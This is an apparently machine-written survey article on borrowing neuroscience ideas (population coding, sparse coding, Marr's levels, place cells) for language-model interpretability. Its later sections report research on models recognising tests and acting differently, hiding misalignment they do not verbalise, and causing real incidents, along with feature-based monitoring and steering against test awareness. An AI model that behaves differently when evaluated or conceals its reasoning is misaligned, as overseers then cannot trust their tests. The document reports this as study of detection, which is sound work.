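# Theories of biological intelligence in AI interpretability and evaluation

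## What is borrowed from the study of brains and animals

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them. Engineers choose the network's layout, the data and the goal of training, but nobody writes the procedure that the finished network follows. For the largest networks, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, nobody can yet fully explain that procedure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the problem, describes a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

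Neuroscientists, psychologists and students of animal behaviour have only ever worked on systems they did not design, a position computer scientists are not used to. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) argues for borrowing from cognitive science on these grounds, since the field has some 70 years of practice in working out how a mind operates from the outside. AI researchers have drawn on three groups of ideas from these fields: theories of how neurons compute, theories of modularity (the division of a system into parts with separate jobs), and theories of adaptive behaviour, which explain what an animal does by the conditions that shaped it. Some of these ideas have worked well in AI research and others badly, partly because of how language models are built.

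### How a language model turns a sentence into a prediction

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer takes in text and predicts what comes next. Given the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a competent model predicts "Austin".

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A learned table converts the token at each position into a long list of numbers. Researchers call these running lists the residual stream. Every later part of the network reads from the stream and adds its result without erasing what was there, so *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens the stream to a shared memory.

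Each layer of the network has two parts, a set of attention heads and a feed-forward block. If h stands for the stream as it enters a layer, the layer performs two additions (leaving aside a rescaling step):

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

The next layer receives h″. At any depth, the stream is the original list plus everything the layers have added so far, and researchers can ask what each part contributed to the total.

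Attention heads move information between positions. At the last word, "is", a head computes a list of numbers called a query from the stream. It also computes a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The weights add up to one, and the head adds the weighted mix of values to the stream at "is". Information about "Dallas" and "capital" can thus reach the position where the model predicts the next word.

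The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where the W's and b's are learned numbers and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The block expands the list into a much longer one, applies σ to each entry, and compresses the result back to the width of the stream. The entries of the long list are the network's artificial neurons. Barez and colleagues attribute much of the model's retrieval of facts to these blocks. The state Dallas is in is one such fact. After the last layer, the model converts the list at "is" into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

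A *unit* is one artificial neuron or, more generally, one coordinate of a layer's output. Its *activation* is the number it produces for a given input, and the word can also mean the list of these numbers across a layer. A *population* is many units considered together. A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, such as a connection with Texas. The model usually represents a feature as a direction in the space of activations, so many units help represent it.

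### Evaluation and interpretability

Evaluation measures what a model does. An evaluator might ask a model the Dallas question and several hundred like it, then count the right answers. The count doesn't show how the model got to "Austin". The model may have memorized the whole sentence in training, or it may go from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Both procedures get the same score until the test includes a city that the training text never paired with its state's capital.

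Interpretability is the study of the procedure. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined almost exactly this sentence in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward units, made up of 30 million features that are easier to read, and traced which features drove which. Features for Dallas drove features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", drove the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on California features, which they had found with a matching sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The answer therefore depends at least partly on a Texas step, although they also found a shortcut running alongside it. The method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter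 of the prompts they tried.

Behavioural tests and internal analysis do not replace each other. Behavioural tests take little effort and cover a wide range of behaviour, but as Barez and colleagues point out, they can reveal a capability but cannot rule one out. Internal analysis can in principle do more, but it takes a lot of labour and its explanations are often incomplete.

### Three groups of borrowed theory

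Theories of neural computation concern how activity in nerve cells represents information. A dopamine neuron, for example, responds both to how valuable an event is and to how striking it is, so its activity mixes two signals. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a network that separates such overlapping responses. Language models pose the same problem, and researchers use a similar tool, the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. Ba also asks whether the recovered components are the true ones.

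A *module* is a part that carries out one function largely independently of the rest. The classic evidence for modularity in the brain comes from patients. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) cites studies of brain damage showing that a person can lose much of their language and still navigate, reason and do mathematics. The corresponding question for a language model is whether deleting a set of units could remove its grammar but leave its arithmetic intact.

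Researchers who study adaptive behaviour explain a system by the demands on it, as a biologist explains a wing by the aerodynamics of flight. The main demand that training places on a language model is to predict the next token. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when the answer was 29. Counting to 29 is no harder than counting to 30, but "30" is more common in written text, which presumably explains the gap.

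### A guess, a method and a standard of evidence

A borrowed theory can supply a guess about what to look for, a method for finding it, and a standard for what counts as having found it.

| Theory | Guess | Method | Standard of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural computation | Each unit takes part in many features, and few features are active at once | Record many units together and search their joint activity for features | Later stages of the system use the information; it is not enough that an observer can read it |
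| Modularity | Separate functions occupy separate parts | Find a part by contrasting two tasks, then ablate it (remove or replace its activity) | Double dissociation: damage to one part impairs only one function, and damage to another part impairs only the other |
| Adaptive behaviour | Behaviour fits the demands that shaped the system | Run controlled experiments that vary one condition at a time | Construct validity: the test measures the ability in question and not something easier |

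Methods are the easiest thing to borrow, since an ablation in a model takes a few lines of code, but researchers can borrow them without the standard that made them informative. A researcher who reports that a model "represents" something may have shown any one of four things that *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. An internal state may carry information about something, the information may matter for the system's goals, it may be in a format that later stages could process, and the system may in fact use it. The signals leaving the retina, for instance, carry information about which object is in view, but in a form that needs a great deal of further processing.

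The borrowed methods also have known weaknesses. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on the exchange of ideas between neuroscience and machine learning, discusses localization, in which a researcher silences some neurons, sees behaviour change, and concludes that those neurons perform the function. Experiments on artificial networks have shown that this inference can assign a function to the wrong part. The essay also cites proofs that fully describing a network's circuits can require a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Those proofs concern the worst case, so they don't establish how hard it is to find the circuits of actual models. The problem with localization is more pressing because it can affect ordinary experiments.

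A borrowed method can be useful even if the hypothesis that came with it is wrong. For example, if ablation finds no module for arithmetic, the experiment still reveals something about how the network distributes computation.

Researchers cannot learn from an analogy alone where to look for a feature, how to extract it, or what result would expose a false one. Lindsey and colleagues compare features in a model to cells in an organism, but add that the comparison "shouldn't be taken too literally", since cells are well defined and features so far are not. The finding about Texas rests on the swap experiment, not on this comparison. The word "neuron" also needs care. An artificial neuron applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum, while a nerve cell, as He and colleagues stress, has a rich chemistry and distinct working parts.

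### Marr's three levels

People who disagree about how a network works are sometimes answering different questions. In 1982, David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, set out a way to separate these questions, and much of brain science has used it since. His standard example is a cash register.

The *computational* level concerns what problem the machine solves and why that problem is the right one. A cash register adds, and addition suits a shop partly because the bill should not depend on the order in which the cashier rings up the goods. The *algorithmic* level concerns how the machine represents the numbers and what steps it takes. It might add decimal digits from right to left and carry, so that 89 plus 12 gives 101, or it might work in binary, where 1011001 plus 0001100 gives 1100101. The *implementation* level concerns what physical parts carry out the steps, such as gears or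 silicon. Many procedures can solve the same problem, and a single procedure can run on many devices.

In the Dallas example, the model's task at the computational level is to predict the next token. Whether it passes through Texas or recalls a stored sentence is an algorithmic question, and which units and heads carry out the process is a question of implementation. He and colleagues found in 2024 that interpretability research had concentrated on implementation and somewhat neglected the computational level. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), which also sorts the research by Marr's scheme, concludes that the explanations so far are partial and cover processes simpler than the models' high-level abilities.

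Marr's levels can also help explain a disagreement in hindsight. Several teams had studied small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, and reported conflicting accounts of the circuits inside. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the circuits do differ, but the networks share one solution at a more abstract level. The paper reached this finding through a new analysis of the networks and used Marr's levels only afterwards, to explain why the earlier accounts conflicted.

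Ku and colleagues recommend starting at Marr's computational level when studying a language model, because people wrote the training objective and know exactly what it is, whereas nobody has a written objective for the brain. Another group, He and colleagues, is more cautious, with some reason. Engineers trained image classifiers to recognise objects, but the classifiers relied heavily on surface texture, where people rely on shape. One could say that these networks solve the same problem as human vision by a different procedure, or that they solve a different problem, sorting textures. Marr's levels do not determine which description is right. Procedure and implementation may also be harder to tell apart in a neural network than in a brain, because artificial units are so simple.

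### Where a brain and a model differ

Many of the differences between brains and models make models easier to study. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists them. Researchers can record every unit in a network for millions of inputs and read the strength of every connection. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to brains. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reports that recording almost a whole nervous system neuron by neuron had succeeded only in the worm *C. elegans* and the zebrafish, and that the record for mice was about a million neurons at once. Researchers can also intervene more easily in models, by setting any activation to any value, copying activations from one run to another, or deleting a whole layer. A method that has disappointed in neuroscience because researchers lacked this access may therefore work better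 on models.

A model also gives the same activations for the same input once the researcher has fixed the sources of randomness. A nerve cell's response to the same stimulus varies from trial to trial, and many of neuroscience's statistical tools exist to deal with that noise.

Unlike a patient with a rare brain injury, a neural network is easy to copy, so researchers can damage a copy and keep the original, and laboratories on different continents can examine the same network. For example, Olah and his colleagues identify one unit of the image model InceptionV1 as a car detector, and anyone can check this. However, researchers who borrow statistics from psychology can't count a thousand copies of one model as a thousand subjects.

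All this applies only to people with access to the network itself. As Ku and colleagues note, the companies behind many leading systems do not release the weights (the learned connection strengths), so outsiders can study only behaviour, much like psychologists before brain recording.

Other differences remove assumptions that biological theories depend on. A language model has no body to feed or protect, so explanations that appeal to hunger or danger do not apply to it. It also has no metabolic budget. One account of brain modularity, reviewed by He and colleagues, is that evolution favoured modules because they use energy more efficiently. Standard training does not penalize active units or long connections, so this account gives no reason to expect modules in a language model, though they might arise for another reason. Nor does a model have an evolutionary history. Biologists learn a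 great deal by comparing related species, whose brains develop under the control of inherited genes. Mineault and colleagues think such comparisons would need substantial reworking before they could apply to networks that have no inherited genes.

Unlike a rat, a language model is trained on much of the internet, including the psychology literature with its classic experiments and their correct answers. An evaluator who gives a model a well-known puzzle from developmental psychology therefore cannot tell from the score alone whether the model has the ability being tested or learned the answer in training. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that even one copy of a test in the training data can inflate a model's score. They also describe models that recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, a problem that new test material would not solve.

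## From single neurons to sparse features

Neuroscientists have disagreed for decades about how much the activity of one nerve cell can reveal. In 1972 the visual physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for psychology, which held that perception rests on a fairly small number of highly selective cells, each responding to a pattern about as complex as the things words name. If he was right, researchers could explain much of perception by finding these cells and listing what each responds to.

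*Population coding* spreads information over many cells. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues showed this for the direction in which a monkey moves its arm. Each cell in the motor cortex fires most for one preferred direction and less as the movement turns away from it, so a moderate response from one cell is consistent with many directions. But the sum of all the cells' preferred directions, each weighted by how strongly its cell fires, points close to the direction in which the arm is moving.

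*Mixed selectivity* means that a single cell responds to a combination of conditions. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported in 2013 that many cells in the monkey prefrontal cortex behave this way. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one could still read the task conditions from the population after leaving out the individually selective cells. Mixed responses can also be useful. Suppose an animal must act when exactly one of two conditions, A and B, holds (each is 0 or 1). No weighted sum of A and B separates the cases where it should act from those where it shouldn't. A cell that responds only when both hold supplies the product AB, and the weighted sum A + B − 2AB equals 1 when exactly one condition holds and 0 otherwise.

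*Sparse coding* concerns how many cells are active at once. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of patterns from which one could rebuild any small patch of a natural photograph using only a few patterns at a time. In its most common form, the method chooses patterns D and strengths a for each patch x so as to minimise

‖x − Da‖² + λ Σ|aᵢ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ. The resulting patterns were short, oriented edges, much like those that drive cells in the primary visual cortex.

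These theories conflict less than they seem to. Barlow also thought that the brain represents a scene with as few active cells as it can, and sparse coding puts that idea in a form a computer can calculate. But one cell is no longer enough, because sparse coding represents every patch as a combination of patterns. In the arm example, by contrast, a large share of the cells fire for every movement. Mixed selectivity describes what drives a single cell, and it is compatible with few or many cells being active.

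### Selective units and important units

Hu and colleagues argue that research on artificial networks has developed in a similar way. Early studies of image classifiers found units that responded to recognisable objects and resembled Barlow's cells. This made it easy to assume that the most selective units contributed most to classification.

In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues tested whether more selective units matter more to a network's performance. They gave each unit a selectivity score, (m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂), where m₁ is its average activation for its favourite class of image and m₂ is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. They then ablated units and measured how much performance dropped. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports their finding that selectivity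 did not predict how much a unit contributed to the network's performance on new images.

Later work has narrowed that conclusion. The same 2026 paper describes an ablation study by Zhou and colleagues that measured accuracy separately for each class and found that the accuracy of particular classes depends mostly on a few units. This can easily be missed in overall accuracy, because in a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, losing one class completely lowers the total by at most a tenth of a percentage point. David Bau and colleagues showed in 2020 that some interpretable units have causal effects. For example, in a network that generates pictures of scenes, switching off units that matched trees removed trees from the picture.

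Some units in language models also matter a good deal. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) studies "Rosetta neurons", units that have a close counterpart in a separately trained model. The small language model Pythia-160M has 2,672 of them among its 36,864 feed-forward units. Setting them all to zero at once damaged the model's predictions far more than zeroing the same number of other units from the same layers. Because the units were removed together, the result is only weak evidence about any single one.

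Removing units one at a time can also mislead because a feature can matter a great deal even when each unit that carries it matters very little. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) demonstrates this in a language model with units designed to be readable. One of these units separates function words, such as "the", from content words, and ablating it had a negligible effect on the model's predictions. But removing the direction for this distinction from the layer's whole output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of equal size. Training had spread the distinction over many units, so the model could lose any one of them with little effect. Morcos's result is therefore weaker evidence against interpretable features than it first appeared.

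### Three features in two units

A unit can also carry several features. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the storage of more features than there are units by giving the features overlapping directions. Researchers at Anthropic studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks small enough to understand completely. The smallest useful example has two units and three features, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane:

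d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The network stores a set of active features by adding their directions. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the sum with that feature's direction. The dot product of any direction with itself is 1, and with each of the others it is cos 120° = −0.5.

If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the two units hold (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, so the two units have stored the three features without loss.

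If features 1 and 2 are both active at full strength, each has a reading of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Feature 3 has a reading of −1, which the cut removes, so the network recovers the right pair at half the right strength. When the strengths are unequal, the network can lose a feature altogether. With feature 1 at strength 1 and feature 2 at 0.4, the readings are 0.8 and −0.1, so the cut removes feature 2. If all three features are active at full strength, their directions cancel and the units hold (0, 0), the same as when nothing is active.

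So the scheme works only if features are rarely active together. Suppose each of the three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Among inputs with any active feature, about 1% have more than one, and the network represents nearly every input correctly. If each feature is active on half of inputs, 57% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one.

In a space of d dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of around 1/√d. For 4,096 dimensions that is about 0.016, compared with 0.5 in the plane. A large model can therefore store far more features than it has units, with small errors that become serious only when many features are active together.

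Someone who recorded the first unit in the example would see it go to 1 for one feature and to −0.5 for two others, and might conclude that it has no clear meaning. Interpretability researchers call such a unit *polysemantic*. It resembles a cell with mixed selectivity, but the cell that responds to A and B together computes something that a later cell needs, while the mixing in the example only saves space. Recording from one unit may not be enough to tell the two cases apart.

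### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

If a model's features are sparse, sparse coding is a reasonable way to look for them. A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations h from the model and computes feature strengths z, from which it rebuilds the activations as ĥ. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, it computes

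z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

and in its basic version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ|zᵢ|

This is nearly the objective from 1996. The activations h take the place of the photograph, the columns of W_dec are the patterns, and z holds their strengths, which here cannot be negative. The main change is that a sparse autoencoder learns one formula that computes the strengths in a single step, whereas Olshausen and Field's method solves a new minimisation problem for every patch. The single step is less accurate but fast enough for enormous amounts of text.

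The penalty also makes the estimated strengths too low. For a single feature whose true strength is 1, minimising (1 − z)² + αz gives z = 1 − α/2. A common variant, TopK, avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths.

Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer transformer in 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its main commercial models, in May 2024. It found many interpretable features in Sonnet, some of which appeared relevant to safety. The Sonnet result mattered because techniques that work on toy networks often fail on large ones.

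Some sparse features also pass the stricter test of changing what the model does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, close to chance. They traced the drop to the attention heads, where a feature connected with refusal interacted with features for harm and turned attention away from the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

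In everyday safety work, the problem is often the number of feature activations. Researchers at Anthropic find a transcript in which a model behaved worryingly, see which features were active, and use the important ones to monitor other transcripts. But Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) explains that an autoencoder lists features for every token, so even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of activations, many of them about syntax. One remedy is to average the activations over a whole message before looking for features. Another language model, used as a judge, preferred the resulting descriptions 77% of the time. However, they were less useful for identifying a particular message from a set of ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for the token-by-token features.

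Sparse autoencoders also leave out a good deal of information that the model uses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing a model's activations with the reconstruction ĥ. With the best autoencoders of the time, the model's predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

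### Whose features are they?

A more basic worry is that the features may come from the autoencoder rather than the model. If the model contains a definite list of features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same list, but they often find different ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The runs differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values. The researchers counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

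The features also depend on the size of the autoencoder. In a larger one, a single feature for cars may split into several for different kinds of car, and the autoencoder's training objective gives no way to tell which level of detail the model itself uses.

Features can also absorb one another, because this can lower the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model has one direction for words that begin with S and another, at right angles to it, for the word "short". Whenever "short" appears, both are present at strength 1, so an autoencoder that has learned these two directions reconstructs the activations with a total activity of 2. If the diagonal between the two replaces the "short" direction, the reconstruction is still perfect, but only one feature is active, at a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is smaller. The feature for words beginning with S is then inactive on "short", and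 someone using it as a detector would miss that word without knowing it.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features mattered less, which partly answers the problem of differing runs. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, while removing a quarter as many stable features did much more. Unstable features were also more superficial. An automatic system for describing features used the word "substring" for 38.9% of the unstable ones and 11.3% of the stable ones.

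Taken together, the unstable features from one run spanned much the same subspace (the set of all combinations of their directions) as those from another, so they were not simply noise. A subspace can be stable even when the features in it are not. In four dimensions, for example, one run might find the four axes, (1, 0, 0, 0) and so on, while another might find (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Both sets span the whole space, but every feature in one has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every feature in the other, so none counts as having reappeared under the 0.7 rule. Something like this would happen whenever a concept takes up several dimensions, as a curved family of features does, because there are then many equally good ways to place the axes.

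This is good evidence that autoencoders pick up real structure in a model's activations. It doesn't show that the individual features are unique, which matters to a researcher who wants to name a feature or switch it off. Stability across runs is still a useful filter, particularly because automatic descriptions can sound plausible even for features found in networks with random weights. But it doesn't protect against absorption, because the training objective rewards absorption and the same error may appear in every run.

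### The return of the single neuron

In the autumn of 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on single units too early. The best known of them, Nick Cammarata, had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. One famous circuit in the image model InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature over a set of unrelated dog units, from which later units could recover it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now says that he and his colleagues misread the circuit, because no later unit uses that combination of dog units. He attributes the jumbled units in the model's last layers to flaws in its design. With ordinary improvements to the design and the same size and training data, he could easily interpret 99 to 100% of the units in the last layer.

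Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. He treats a unit's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that roughly 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main job. He calls his essay a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on what counts as a single job and how far one looks into weak activations.

His colleagues at the company Goodfire have published more systematic tests. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, or experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of unit activations in those blocks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given short written descriptions of the units, a judge model could also predict with 95% accuracy whether a unit would fire in a passage. That test was fairly easy, because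 the comparison was with random text.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and measured how many units each of 23 models needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more units. Anyone who wants to follow a whole computation has to deal with all of those units, so the smaller share helps little. The post does not test whether the units are interpretable, so its results neither support nor undermine Cammarata's 90% estimate.

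Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that researchers had been wrong to focus on what activates a feed-forward unit rather than on what the unit adds to the residual stream. Each unit adds a fixed direction, scaled by its activation. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two things that look unrelated, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. However, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many units, so knowledge of a fact is still distributed even if its parts are readable.

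None of this rules out superposition in the residual stream. Pythia-160M has 36,864 feed-forward units writing to a stream with 768 dimensions, or 48 units per dimension, so the directions they write must overlap. Even if each unit had a clear function, the stream could still mix their outputs so that no one could interpret its individual coordinates. Many sparse autoencoders work on the stream, where the case for them is stronger than it is for the feed-forward units.

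Single units work reasonably well in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected units steered models about as well as trained methods did. The units also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### How the laboratories changed course

By then two of the leading laboratories had moved away from trying to take a network apart into its true components and explain how they work together. The choice of unit had mattered so much because of that aim. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, doubts that he learned much in the first half of that year, when the goal was to improve general scores for reconstruction and interpretability.

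After the team tried sparse autoencoders on specific tasks, Nanda reported in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that they were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler tools worked better, such as probes and steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour). This makes sense, because an autoencoder's main advantage is that nobody has to tell it what to look for.

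Nanda's favourite example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in certain tests but had also become much better at recognising tests. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations for a prompt about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. Subtracting that difference made the model act less as if it were in a test, so they could go back to measuring its behaviour without needing an inventory of its features.

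In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced the DeepMind team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test today and which resemble the tasks they expect to matter later.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. Jack Lindsey, the first author of the study of the Dallas sentence, explained the change in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026) describes the old agenda as an attempt to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, and writes that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year. Anthropic's earlier work was far from full understanding. Its method for tracing features captured only a fraction of the computation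 even on short, simple prompts, and Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits it revealed for a prompt of a few dozen words.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more. Models have also behaved badly in real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems, and the causes need to be investigated. The team now focuses on work likely to help within 6 to 18 months, mainly detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

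Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Training reduces the reconstruction error, which is half of the sparse coding objective, but a passage of text replaces the short list of active features used in a sparse autoencoder. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

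Such descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features, but they can be false even when the reconstruction is good, because training does not directly reward accuracy. The researchers therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods.

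## Patterns across many units: geometry and dynamics

Two sparse autoencoders may find different individual features in a model, yet those features may still span the same subspace. This is one reason to study the activity of many units as a whole. Neuroscientists who record from large numbers of cells do this in two ways. *Population geometry* describes how the activation patterns for different inputs lie relative to one another, including which are close together and whether they form a line, a ring or some other shape. *Population dynamics* describes how a pattern changes over time, for instance whether it settles after an input ends. Ideas about geometry have carried over to language models fairly well, but ideas about dynamics have been harder to apply because nothing inside a standard transformer corresponds neatly to time.

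### Comparing systems by their distances

Suppose someone wants to compare a brain with a model, or two models of different sizes. No unit in one has an obvious partner in the other. In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which avoids matching units by comparing distances. Take three pictures and two small networks, one with two units and one with three:

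| Picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Dog | (3, 0) | (1, 1, 2) |
| Car | (0, 4) | (1, 3, 1) |

For each network, the researcher computes the distance between the patterns for every pair of pictures. In network A, the distances are 3 for cat and dog, 4 for cat and car, and 5 for dog and car. In network B, they are 1, 2 and 2.24. The researcher then correlates the two lists. The pairs rank in the same order in both, so the rank correlation is 1, the highest possible value.

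Three distances can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated networks would agree this well one time in six. With 100 pictures there are 4,950 pairs, so a close match by chance is very unlikely. Researchers also use other measures of distance, such as one minus the correlation between two patterns.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares systems by the distances between their activity patterns. Rotating all of a network's patterns together leaves these distances unchanged, which is useful when features don't line up with single units. But RSA reduces the comparison to one number, and a researcher who wants to know how a network computes something has to look at the shape the patterns form.

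### How a model keeps count of characters

The most detailed study of such a shape in a language model found something resembling a code in rodent brains. A *place cell* in the hippocampus fires when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Different cells' areas overlap and together cover a whole track, so the combination of active cells gives the animal's position more precisely than any one cell could. *Boundary cells* fire when the animal is at a certain distance from a wall, and this distance varies between cells.

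*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model from the Dallas experiment, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum line width, which is common on the internet. In one test prompt the limit was 50 characters, and the last line read "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. A person can see this at a glance, but the model receives only tokens, with no information about their widths. It has to count the characters in the current line, work out the maximum width from earlier lines, and compare the room left with the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

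The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and Haiku placed the line breaks correctly with high probability by the third line. Using a method related to the sparse autoencoder, they found ten features that track the character count. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, much as each place cell is active in one part of a track. The ranges get wider as the count rises, similar to how animals' sense of number becomes less precise for larger numbers.

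The researchers then averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie in order along a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95% of the variance (the spread) among them. The ten features mark points along this curve, and the two or three active at any time locate the model's state between those points. A linear probe read the count from the stream almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. Someone who relied on the probe alone might have concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line instead of a curve.

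A straight line would represent the counts poorly because the model repeatedly rescales its activations, so it can't stretch a line far enough to keep 150 positions well apart. Giving each count its own dimension would take up 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions is a compromise between the two. The researchers simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, each attracting its nearest neighbours and repelling the rest, and the points formed a similarly rippled curve. The ripples may come simply from packing many ordered values into a small space, and they need no biological explanation.

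The curve also makes it easier to compare two numbers. An attention head scores a pair of positions by the dot product of a query and a key. Here the query depends on the character count c at the current word, and the key depends on the line width k, which the model stores at the previous line break. If the model represented both numbers along straight lines, the dot product would be proportional to c × k. At 42 characters, a line of width 150 would then score three times as high as a line of width 50, although it has far more room left.

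Now suppose that the counts and widths lie around a circle, at angles αc and αk. If the head's weights rotate the counts by a further αε, the dot product becomes

cos(α(k − c − ε))

This is largest when k − c = ε, that is, when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads, which they call boundary heads, that do this by twisting the count curve until it lines up with the width curve at a small offset. A plain circle would give too broad a peak. At 2 degrees per character, being wrong by ten characters would lower the score only from 1 to 0.94. The extra bends in the real curve sharpen the peak.

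A single boundary head can't distinguish all the distances that matter. One head's output, for example, was similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and their summed outputs separate these distances. The heads drive features that are active at particular distances from the end of the line, much as boundary cells are active at particular distances from a wall. Near the end of the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next word are represented in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, such a boundary scored 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

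### Interventions and an illusion

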